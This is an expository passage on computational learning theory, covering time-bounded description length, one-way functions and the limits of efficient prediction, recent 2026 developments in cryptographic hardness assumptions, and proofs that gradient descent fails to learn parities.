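The time-bounded description length K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It is never much more than the length of x, because a program can contain x and print it. As t grows, K^t(x) falls towards K(x). Unlike K(x), K^t(x) is computable, although the obvious method of trying every program takes exponential time.

Leonid Levin proposed a way to score programs without a fixed limit on running time. A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds as much as one more bit of program. The score measures how long a search for the program would take. If a computer runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of L bits a share 2^(−L) of its time, it completes t steps of that program after about 2^L · t steps in total, and the logarithm of this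 number is L + log t. A cipher program of 148 bits that runs for about a million (2^20) steps has a score of 168, so the search needs about 2^168 steps to reach its output.

Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so it penalizes slow programs very little. For the RSA rule of Kearns and Valiant with a 2,048-bit N, a program that has one of the prime factors built in is about 1,024 bits longer than one that finds the factors itself. On the usual estimate, published methods factor such a number in about 2^112 steps, which adds only 112 to Levin's measure. The program without the built-in factor therefore counts as much simpler, although a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 160 million years to run it. K^t with a polynomial time limit excludes that program, which is why most of the theory uses K^t.

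Hirahara and Nanashima define the time-bounded universal prior Q^t(x) as the probability that a universal machine outputs x when it receives t coin flips as its program and stops after t steps. Q^t gives a weight of about 2^(−s) to any source with an s-bit program that runs comfortably within the time limit. The argument that limits total prediction error to about s bits under the uncomputable prior therefore also works for that source under Q^t.

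### Why a time limit is not enough

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, and its program takes 5,000 bits. If t is longer than the generator's running time, every string it produces has a K^t of at most about 5,128. A random million-bit string has a K^t close to a million, and the chance that it falls below 10,000 is less than 2^(−990,000). An algorithm that computed K^t could therefore tell the generator's strings from random ones. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can compute K^t on every string, or even approximate it well enough to tell 5,000 from a million.

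The time-bounded prior therefore contains the hypotheses that efficient predictors cannot learn. With unlimited time to compute its predictions, a predictor using this prior would learn the generator's sequence after roughly 5,000 bits, but an efficient predictor does no better than chance for all one million bits.

This argument leaves open whether K^t is hard to compute on typical strings, and whether it might be hard even in a world without cryptography. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) settles both questions by proving that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t of at least (1 + ε)n steps, for any constant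 ε > 0, so a stricter limit in this range does not remove the hardness.

The equivalence may seem surprising because K^t is easy to guess. Random strings hardly compress, so an algorithm that always answers with the string's length is nearly right almost every time. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm with even a slightly better success rate would be enough to break one-way functions.

The proof that the hardness of K^t yields a one-way function uses a function f whose input is a number ℓ and a string of n + c bits, where c is a small constant. f runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps and outputs ℓ together with the result. Inverting f on (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t steps. Anyone who could invert f could therefore find K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, ... until an inversion succeeded.

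The remaining difficulty is that an inverter only has to succeed on typical outputs of f, while the theorem concerns uniformly random strings z. Every n-bit z has a shortest program of at most n + c bits. A random input to f specifies the right length with probability 1/(n + c), and then contains the right program with probability at least 2^(−(n+c)). The pair of z and its K^t therefore appears among the outputs of f at most about n · 2^c times less often than z appears among uniformly random strings. So an inverter that fails rarely enough on the outputs of f must also succeed on most random strings.

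In the other direction, the test with the million-bit generator is too weak. An algorithm that errs on a tiny fraction of strings could err on all of the generator's outputs, since there are at most 2^128 of them. Liu and Pass use a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few bits, on the order of log n, and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. If its outputs make up one string in a million, an algorithm that errs on one string in a billion must be right on nearly all of them. The algorithm can then detect that the outputs have slightly shorter programs than random strings do.

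Russell Impagliazzo and Levin had already proved in 1990 that one-way functions exist exactly when no efficient method can extrapolate every polynomial-time program. Extrapolating a program means taking the beginning of its output and sampling a continuation with the right probabilities. Together with Liu and Pass's theorem, this result implies that measuring time-bounded description length on typical strings is feasible exactly when predicting what comes next is feasible.

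### Prediction from an approximation to K^t

If someone found an efficient way to approximate K^t, it would still not be obvious how to use it for prediction. The time-bounded version of Solomonoff's rule weights a candidate symbol by the sum of 2^(−K^t) over all sequences that begin with the past data and that symbol. There are exponentially many such sequences, so being able to approximate K^t for any one of them is not enough to compute the sum efficiently. Hirahara and Nanashima found a way around this problem.

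They assume there is an efficient randomised algorithm that, for every string x and time limit t, outputs a number between K(x) and K^t(x) plus a term of order log n. Under this assumption, their Theorem 2.1 gives a single algorithm, running in time polynomial in t, that predicts any sequence from a source with an s-bit program and running time t. Once the sequence is long enough, the algorithm's predictions are within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions.

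"Long enough" means on the order of s · n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) blocks of n bits, apart from logarithmic factors. For a 1,000-bit source with one-bit blocks and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 10^14 blocks, ignoring constants. If the algorithm knows the total length in advance and is allowed a longer running time, t^O(1/δ), it needs only on the order of s/(ε²δ) blocks, or about a million in this example. The analysis of the uncomputable ideal requires the same amount of data. Any universal predictor, however slow, provably needs at least about s/ε² + s/δ blocks, which is 110,000 here. An efficient approximation to K^t would thus let a polynomial-time learner use nearly as little data as Solomonoff induction.

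The proof depends on a chain rule for information, under which the description length of a pair (x, y) is about the description length of x plus that of y given x. This always holds for ordinary K, up to a small term, but Goldberg and colleagues note that it does not hold in general for time-bounded versions. One-way functions give a counterexample. Let f be a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output, and let y be a random n-bit string. A fast program of about n bits can print the pair (f(y), y) by storing y and computing f(y). Since f(y) alone already takes about n bits to describe, the chain rule would imply that a fast program of only a few bits can turn f(y) into y. An attacker could find that program by trying every program that short, so f would not be one-way. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that the time-bounded chain rule does hold if K^t can be approximated efficiently.

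Hirahara and Nanashima's assumption is weaker than P = NP, and it also follows if every problem in NP is easy on typical inputs. It is probably still false, because it would break all cryptography based on one-way functions. It differs slightly from the condition in Liu and Pass. Hirahara and Nanashima assume an algorithm that works on every string or, equivalently, one that works on typical strings and reports when it cannot find the answer. Liu and Pass's equivalence with one-way functions also covers algorithms that sometimes give a wrong answer without warning. Nobody has shown how to turn such an algorithm into one that always reports its failures.

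Goldberg and colleagues compare five learning tasks of decreasing strength. The strongest is universal extrapolation, the task that Solomonoff induction performs. Distribution learning comes next. The learner sees independent samples and must build a sampler that imitates their source. A distribution learner can be used to build a PAC learner, so PAC learning is no harder. Agnostic learning is more demanding than PAC learning because no rule in the class need fit the labels perfectly. The weakest task is heuristic PAC learning, where the learner only has to do well on most rules. If one-way functions exist, even heuristic PAC learning is infeasible for the rules that small circuits compute. An efficient approximation to K^t would make universal extrapolation feasible.

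| Condition | Consequence for efficient prediction |
|---|---|
| P = NP | The time-bounded version of Solomonoff's rule is easy to run |
| An efficient algorithm approximates K^t on every string | One algorithm predicts every source that has a short, fast program |
| No one-way functions exist | Extrapolation works on typical outputs of polynomial-time programs |
| One-way functions exist | Even heuristic PAC learning of small circuits fails |

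The first condition implies the second, and the second implies the third. The fourth is the negation of the third, so exactly one of those two holds. No one knows whether the first three are equivalent.

Their survey also covers "white-box" learning, in which the learner receives the code that generates its labelled examples. Even this form of learning is connected to inverting one-way functions, because code that easily produces examples may give no easy way to predict the label of a given input.

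### Compressing one step at a time

Hirahara and Nanashima's Theorem 2.3, which needs no unproven assumption, states that an efficient algorithm can predict a source's next bit as accurately as one likes, at all but a small fraction of positions, exactly when the source compresses well step by step. To define this condition, suppose a sequence of N bits is divided into blocks of n bits, and the time-bounded prior encodes each block using programs that can read all the earlier blocks. The source compresses well step by step if, for every constant ε, there are a block length and a polynomial time limit for which the expected total number of bits exceeds the source's entropy (the average number of bits needed by an ideal code that knows the source) by at most εN.

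The million-bit pseudorandom string shows how different this is from having a short, fast program. If the string is cut into 8-bit blocks, a program for the next block could contain the 128-bit seed and run the generator, but storing the 8 bits directly takes fewer bits. The earlier blocks determine the seed, but no program within the time limit can work it out from them. Each of the 125,000 blocks therefore needs about 8 bits, or about a million in total, compared with 5,128 for the whole string at once. K^t counts the seed once, whereas step-by-step compression counts it again each time a program uses it. With much longer blocks, the seed would add little to the length per bit of output, and a source with a fixed 128-bit seed would count as compressible under the theorem. This is consistent, because searching through a fixed number of seeds also counts as efficient in theory. For the source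 to be impossible to predict efficiently in this sense, the seed must grow with the length of the sequence.

For an efficient learner, the useful measure of simplicity is how much new information each step requires beyond what the learner can extract from earlier steps. A rule with a very short description may still look complex throughout by this measure.

The theorem also gives a kind of best efficient predictor. Hirahara and Nanashima construct one family of polynomial-time algorithms, with members for different running times and accuracies. If any efficient algorithm can predict a source, some member of the family can too. They present this as support for Blier and Ollivier's 2018 observation that trained deep networks compress their data well step by step, even after accounting for their large number of parameters. The theorem does not show that a neural network matches the family, which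 may be far too slow to use in practice. The theorem covers only single bits or blocks of constant length, with a constant error. Whether the equivalence extends to long blocks is open.

### Sampling without conditioning

Drawing a sequence from the time-bounded universal prior is easy. One flips t coins, runs the resulting bits as a program for t steps and keeps the output. Prediction, however, requires a continuation of the data already seen. One could draw whole sequences until one began with that data, but if the shortest suitable program has 5,128 bits, this would take up to about 2^5128 attempts.

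*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) constructs a universal process that an efficient program can sample and that gives adequate weight to every process within a polynomial time limit. However, if one-way functions exist, no efficient program can sample from it conditionally on past data.

Even so, unconditional samples are useful for learning. In their set-up, an unknown process generates inputs that may depend on one another in complicated ways, and a fixed rule from a known class labels them. The learner draws complete sequences from the universal process and uses them to judge which differences between rules are likely to matter. It never has to predict the inputs. For every input process within the limit, its total number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even if the process itself is unlearnable.

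The drawback is the running time, which grows roughly as T^d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. This is feasible for classes with a small fixed d, such as thresholds on a line. A cipher with a 128-bit key gives a class with a VC dimension of up to 128, and running T^128 steps is infeasible. If the learner has conditional samples and a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, the running time falls to a polynomial in T and d. Voitovych and colleagues compare the general method to Levin's search because it handles every fast process with a bounded overhead that depends on the length of that process's program.

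The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked what a model learns from a source whose conditional probabilities it cannot compute efficiently. His example is a one-way function f. It is easy to generate the pair (f(x), x) by choosing x first, but no efficient method can predict x from f(x). In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) treats a trained model as an efficient rule for assigning a probability to each next symbol. The model may have any polynomial number of weights, and it never gives a possible string a probability below some exponentially small level. Softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, ensures this lower limit.

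Suppose the data are strings from a pseudorandom generator, each generated from a fresh random seed. Fortnow proved that the best model of this kind is almost exactly the uniform distribution, which assigns probability one half to each value of the next bit. The divergence between the two is smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c, where n is the length of the strings.

The reason takes only a few steps. Let μ be the model with the lowest average log loss on the generator's strings:

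1. The uniform model has a loss of exactly n bits on every string. Since μ is the best, its average loss on the generator's strings is at most n.
2. Computing the loss of μ on a given string is efficient. If its average were noticeably different on truly random strings, the loss would serve as a test that breaks the generator. So its average on random strings is also at most n, plus a negligible amount.
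3. On random strings, the average loss of any model is n plus its divergence from the uniform distribution. The divergence must therefore be negligible.

The best efficient model needs about a million bits to encode each of the million-bit strings, while a time-bounded Solomonoff predictor with unlimited computing power would need about 5,128. Better training would not close this gap. If the strings came from a cipher with one fixed key, someone who knew the key could write suitable weights by hand, but here the seed changes with every string. The model would have to infer the seed from the first part of the string, and no choice of weights makes that feasible. Fortnow sees an advantage in this limitation, because a model that cannot compute the exact cause of complex behaviour represents it with probabilities, as people do when they treat a coin toss as random.

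### The assumptions in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. A proof that P = NP might come with an algorithm too slow to use, which would close the gap only in principle. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish the gap, because problems that are hard in the worst case could still be easy on the random instances that cryptography needs to be hard.

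Even if NP is hard on average, one-way functions may not exist. Nobody has ruled out this hypothetical world, which is called Pessiland. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Nanashima and Hirahara, 2026) shows that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to approximate, within a certain factor, the minimum description length of a program in agnostic learning.

benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, makes the basic point that the candidates for one-way functions are only suspected to be hard. The case for them is mostly that many people have tried to invert them and failed. During the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted one related hypothesis and found new attacks on some cryptographic problems.

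**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes about 2^(n · log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation that an internal Claude model discovered. Both refutations have proofs in Lean.

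The improvement grows very slowly with n. If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still about 97 percent of n for a million variables and about 66 percent for 2^100 variables. The result matters mainly because other theorems depend on ETH. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had used ETH to show that finding k mutual friends in a network of n people takes about n^k steps. They had used its strong version, SETH, which is also refuted, to show that certain comparisons between n items take about n² steps. These conclusions may still be true, but they are no longer supported, and neither is any bound on learning time that rests on ETH or SETH. Quantum Zeitgeist describes an attempt by Fallahpour and colleagues to derive one-way functions from ETH, which also relies on the refuted assumption.

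The important distinction for cryptography is between exponential security, where every attack takes at least 2^(cn) steps, and superpolynomial security, where attacks only have to take longer than any polynomial. In the local generators that Daniely and Vardi use for their result on three-layer circuits, each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed, so its value rules out some combinations of those bits. Finding the seed is therefore a k-SAT problem with one variable for each seed bit. The OpenAI algorithm works for every fixed k, so no such generator has exponential security. Daniely and Vardi's result still holds because it only requires security against polynomial-time attacks.

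Functions with larger circuits are less exposed to the new algorithm. Translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds about one variable for each gate, so a function with n-bit inputs and n² gates gives about n² variables. The new algorithm would then take longer than trying all 2^n inputs. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for problems such as Travelling Salesman. He adds that the new algorithm is far too slow to speed up every problem in NP in this way, since the exponent in its running time would have to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n.

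**Lattices.** On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as n^O(log n) when the number of structured components is fixed, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and earlier attacks need less computation. CIRG expects improvements. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also says that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

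Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks other results in the papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Qian's theorem about networks with two hidden layers is therefore still supported, because it only requires the problem to be hard on some lattices, structured or not. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that use the refutation of ETH to break structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks, too, are evidence only against exponential security.

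In early December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

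Neither company has named the systems. The guidance that Matishak and Martin describe suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. That would be odd advice if factoring had become easy, but this is only indirect evidence. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, stresses that public-key encryption depends on much narrower questions than P versus NP, and that there is little evidence that problems such as factoring are hard. A fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers would remove the basis of Kearns and Valiant's RSA and factoring reductions and of Naor and Reingold's five-layer functions. An algorithm that took somewhat more than polynomial time would undermine Kharitonov's bound for circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates, which assumes that factoring resists nearly exponential attacks, but not the results that assume only superpolynomial security.

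The general gap is much more robust than any of these candidates, because a single one-way function is enough to build pseudorandom functions. Closing the gap would require breaking every candidate, including those nobody has thought of yet. Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is. Liu and Pass regard it as artificial, and their own theorem gives a more natural test, in which the gap closes only if K^t becomes easy to compute on almost all strings.

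If any one-way function exists, some rules computed by polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn. This does not guarantee that a network with two or five layers can compute those rules, so the results about shallow networks depend on the particular candidate functions they use.

Weaker security also means that rules must be longer to be hard to learn. If the best attack on a k-bit key takes 2^k steps, a 128-bit key prevents any learner limited to fewer than 2^128 steps from learning the rule. If an attack takes only 2^√k steps, the same protection requires a key of 16,384 bits, or two kilobytes. Solomonoff induction would still learn the rule from a modest number of examples, roughly proportional to the key's length. An efficient learner could now learn many rules with keys of a few hundred or a few thousand bits.

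## Proofs of what gradient descent cannot learn

The limits described so far apply to every efficient learner, and they depend on the unproven assumption that secure cryptography exists. Gradient descent has further limits that can be proved without this assumption. Under certain conditions, it fails to learn rules that another algorithm can learn in a fraction of a second. The standard example is the parity function.

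### Parities and Gaussian elimination

A parity function outputs 1 if a hidden subset of its input bits contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2^n such functions on n bits, one for each subset. Describing one takes about n bits to specify the subset, plus a short program to count the 1s.

Finding the subset is a problem in linear algebra. Suppose the inputs have four bits, and let s₁ be 1 if the first bit belongs to the subset and 0 if not, and likewise for s₂, s₃ and s₄. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, each example gives an equation:

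| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first and last equations cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. Adding the second and third leaves s₄ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset consists of the first, third and fourth bits. This method, called Gaussian elimination, takes roughly a million elementary steps for n = 100.

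Some examples add no new information. The input 1010, for instance, gives an equation that is just the sum of the first two. A few extra examples make up for this, and *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) puts the number needed at n plus a term of order log n. As with the cipher keys, each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. For 100-bit inputs, the chance that any wrong subset still fits after 110 examples is less than one in a thousand.

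Little more than a hundred examples contain enough information for Solomonoff induction to learn a parity. Gradient descent has difficulty because of the way it uses the examples. Informal accounts sometimes include the mistaken claim that parities need an intractable number of examples.

Gaussian elimination fails to learn parities when some labels are wrong, because adding equations also adds their errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that learns parities despite such errors in subexponential time. The results below concern parities whose labels are all correct.

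### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in the 1990s to study learners that have access only to averages over the data. Such a learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives that function's average over all examples, with an error of at most a tolerance τ.

Averages give very little information about a parity. In the rule above, with the subset {1, 3, 4}, the third bit equals the label exactly half the time, because the first and fourth bits make the label equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the third bit is. The third bit also equals the label exactly half the time for every other subset except {3}.

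Choosing a different query doesn't avoid this problem. To show this, we can write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 in both inputs and labels, so that the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they have zero correlation, and we can treat the 2^n parities as perpendicular axes in a space of 2^n dimensions. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of any one query with all the parities add up to at most 1. A query can therefore have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For all the others, the learner may receive the same answer as if the labels were coin flips.

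Since the label has only two values, every query is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part that is the label times a function of the input. Only the second part carries information about the subset.

Each query thus rules out at most 1/τ² subsets, so a learner needs about 2^n · τ² queries, a figure that *From Approximation to Emergence* also gives. With n = 100 and a tolerance of 0.001, one query rules out at most a million of about 10^30 subsets, so the learner needs about 10^24 queries. The bound holds however much computing the learner does between queries, so it doesn't rely on any assumption that some problem is hard to compute. Gaussian elimination avoids the bound by using the exact equation from each example.

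### How little the gradient reveals

The gradient is also an average over examples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much it depends on the hidden subset. Let p(x) be the network's output on input x, and h(x) the correct label, +1 or −1. The loss is the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))² over all inputs. For one weight of the network, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The argument has three steps:

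1. The gradient for this weight is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) · g(x). This equals the average of p(x)g(x), which is the same for every parity, minus the average of h(x)g(x), which contains all the information about the subset.
2. The average of h(x)g(x) is the correlation between the parity and the fixed function g. By the same version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these correlations over all 2^n parities add up to the average of g(x)².
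3. The mean square over parities is therefore the average of g(x)² divided by 2^n. Adding up all the weights gives

variance of the gradient across parities ≤ G²/2^n,

where G² is the average squared length of the vector of all the rates g(x).

The bound holds for any architecture and any fixed setting of the weights. A deeper or wider network helps only if G grows exponentially.

For n = 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically about 2^(−50) · G, or 10^(−15) · G. Single-precision arithmetic has 24 significant bits, so its rounding errors, relative to the size of the numbers, are tens of millions of times larger than this. Double precision has 53 bits, so the signal is close to the limit of that precision at n = 100 and well below it at n = 120.

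The random choice of examples hides the signal even more than rounding does. An average over a batch of B examples fluctuates by about 1/√B, so at n = 100 the fluctuations in a batch of a million examples are about a trillion times larger than the signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. The signal at n = 30 is still about 3 × 10^(−5), which single precision can represent easily. Sampling is the more likely obstacle, since a batch would need about a billion examples to bring the fluctuations down to the size of the signal.

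Such a network can still memorise its training data. Abbe and Sandon trained one on 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid with randomly blackened squares. Each image was labelled according to whether its number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

Training fails because the loss is almost perfectly flat and the gradient gives no useful direction, not because it gets stuck in a poor local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parities to show that full-batch gradient descent, which averages over all the data at each step, cannot learn every ReLU network of width proportional to n in polynomially many steps. This is a worst-case result, so most functions that such networks compute might still be easy to learn.

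*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) extends the variance bound to any class of rules whose outputs on two different inputs are nearly independent when the rule is chosen at random. One example is Learning with Errors, the problem of recovering a secret vector from noisy linear equations modulo q. Post-quantum encryption relies on this problem, and at the sizes used in practice, the variance of the gradient is around 10^(−800).

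These bounds depend on the distribution of inputs. If every input contained a single 1, the label would reveal whether that bit was in the subset, and the problem would be linear and easy for gradient descent. Takhanov likewise finds that the gradient for Learning with Errors can become informative if the inputs come from a narrow range. Recent attacks on small instances exploit this by transforming the data first. Requiring success on every distribution is very demanding. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that if gradient descent can learn a class of rules on all distributions, then weighted sums of random features (functions fixed before training) can approximate most of those rules.

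### Conditions for the impossibility proofs

A tiny signal does not by itself prove that training fails, because a suitable network might amplify it. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved failure for gradient descent with a little random noise added to each update. They compared training on a random parity with training on coin-flip labels, from which nothing can be learned. If the noise hides the difference between the two gradients at every step, the two runs end with nearly the same distribution of weights, and the network trained on the parity can only guess. Their general bound is

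accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4).

J measures how far the gradients would move the weights in total if the labels were coin flips, σ is the size of the noise, and m is the number of fresh examples in each batch. C is the average squared correlation between two rules drawn at random from the class. For parities, C is 2^(−n), so accuracy stays close to one half with large batches, but the bound does not usefully limit accuracy when each batch has only one example.

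For parities, Abbe and Sandon also proved a sharper version. Once n is large enough, full gradient descent on any network of polynomial size fails if it runs for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, with noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10) and similar limits on the learning rate and the size of the gradients. At n = 1,000, the limits are 2^100 steps and a noise standard deviation of 2^(−50). At n = 100, the step limit is only 1,024, so the theorem is mainly useful for long inputs.

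Abbe and Sandon explain why such conditions are necessary. An exponentially large network could contain a separate part for every subset. A huge learning rate could compensate for the small signal. Without noise, parts of the network could start balanced at a local maximum, where the slightest push from the gradient would grow over time.

The starting weights matter too, because anyone who knows the subset can set the weights to compute its parity before training begins. The theorem avoids this by choosing the subset at random after fixing the network. It also covers most fixed subsets if the starting weights are random and their distribution stays the same when the input bits are reordered, because subsets of the same size are then equally hard to learn. This argument does not work for the parity of all n bits, because there is only one subset of that size.

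Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that whether gradient descent learns this full parity depends on the distribution of the starting weights. If each first-layer weight of a two-layer ReLU network starts at +1 or −1 at random, gradient descent learns it perfectly in polynomially many steps. If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian, noisy gradient descent with a standard loss does no better than guessing after polynomially many steps.

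With weights of ±1, a hidden unit's weighted sum is n − 2k, where k is the number of positions at which the input differs from the weights. Whether k is even or odd determines the parity, up to a fixed sign. The first layer therefore already computes the necessary information, and only the output layer has to be trained. Gaussian weights vary in size, so k is harder to recover from their sum. Abbe and colleagues found that the full parity remains learnable if the ±1 weights receive random perturbations of size up to order 1/n. Their analysis indicates that perturbations of a large enough constant size prevent learning. Whether learning succeeds between these two sizes is an open question.

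The statistical query model cannot explain this failure, because a learner in that model can output a single known function without making any queries. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point and proves that fixed parities are hard to learn for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Any hardness result for a single fixed function must depend on the particular network and training method.

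Real SGD also lacks the artificial noise that most of these proofs add. Its noise comes from the random choice of examples and contains information about the labels. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, therefore call the formal connection between SGD and statistical queries "tenuous". They proved a limit on what ordinary SGD can learn when it uses one example at a time. The rule to learn is sin(u · x), where u is a hidden vector of length √n and the inputs are Gaussian. On inputs of ±1, rules of this form include the parities.

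Barzilai and Shamir showed that a two-layer network of polynomial width, trained with a small learning rate and a simple correlation loss, makes almost no progress for at least e^(n^(1/3)) steps when n is large enough. The weights behave like a random walk in n dimensions and almost never point towards u. Using sine units does not help, even though a single one could represent the rule exactly. The theorem does not cover parities on random bits, but it is good evidence that ordinary networks fail even without the added noise.

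### A network that emulates other algorithms

Abbe and Sandon also show that, for any efficient learning algorithm, they can build a polynomial-size network that reaches almost the same accuracy when trained by SGD on one example at a time. The network and its starting weights do not depend on the rule to be learned. One such network can emulate Gaussian elimination, so it learns parities, even with a small amount of noise in the updates.

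The network works like a computer that uses SGD as its write operation. Some parts perform computations that training leaves unchanged. Others serve as memory, designed so that each SGD step changes selected weights in a controlled way. The network can then store the examples and run the chosen algorithm on them. SGD makes no change when the network already predicts a label correctly, so Abbe and Sandon use a randomisation mechanism to avoid leaving some examples unrecorded.

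With a batch size of one, the gradient depends strongly on the example's label, and a specially built network can extract the corresponding equation. Averaging over many examples mixes their equations together. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing noisy gradient descent as a statistical-query method and SGD with single examples as ordinary learning from samples.

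Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed how the limit depends on batch size and rounding. Suppose gradients lie between −1 and 1 and the computer rounds them to multiples of ρ. If the batch has fewer than 1/(8ρ) examples, SGD on a suitable network can emulate any algorithm that learns from samples. If the batch is much larger than log n/ρ², SGD can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can. With ρ = 2^(−8), emulation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples. With ρ = 2^(−24), it works for batches of up to about two million, which is large for ordinary training. Coarse arithmetic therefore cannot be the whole reason ordinary networks fail on parities. Those networks also start from random weights and lack the machinery to store and combine equations. Barzilai and Shamir call the network used for emulation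 "highly synthetic".

Training a network of polynomial size for polynomially many steps is itself an efficient learning algorithm, so even a network that emulates other learning algorithms cannot learn a pseudorandom function. Emulation therefore makes gradient descent as powerful as the best efficient algorithms, but no more. Some efficient algorithms can learn parities, which ordinary gradient descent cannot, but no efficient algorithm can learn ciphers.

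### Rules that can be learned in stages

Abbe and Sandon show that noisy gradient descent can learn the parity of a random subset of k out of n bits in polynomial time if and only if k stays constant as n grows. Some rules that depend on more bits are also easy to learn because a network can learn them a piece at a time.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity they call the leap. Any rule on bits of ±1 is a weighted sum of products of bits, where each product is the parity of some subset. If the products are put in order, each one adds some number of bits that did not appear in earlier ones. The leap is the largest number that any product adds, in the order that makes this largest number as small as possible.

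For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each product introduces one new bit. The single product x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, because the learner must find all three bits at once. For rules that depend on a fixed number of bits, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about n^(L−1) steps if the leap L is at least 2, and about n steps if it is 1. The table gives the figures for n = 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

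| Rule | Leap | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10,000,000,000 |

SGD should learn the third rule a million times faster than the fourth, even though the third contains everything in the fourth plus a product of three bits. The extra product lets the network find half of the bits before the rest.

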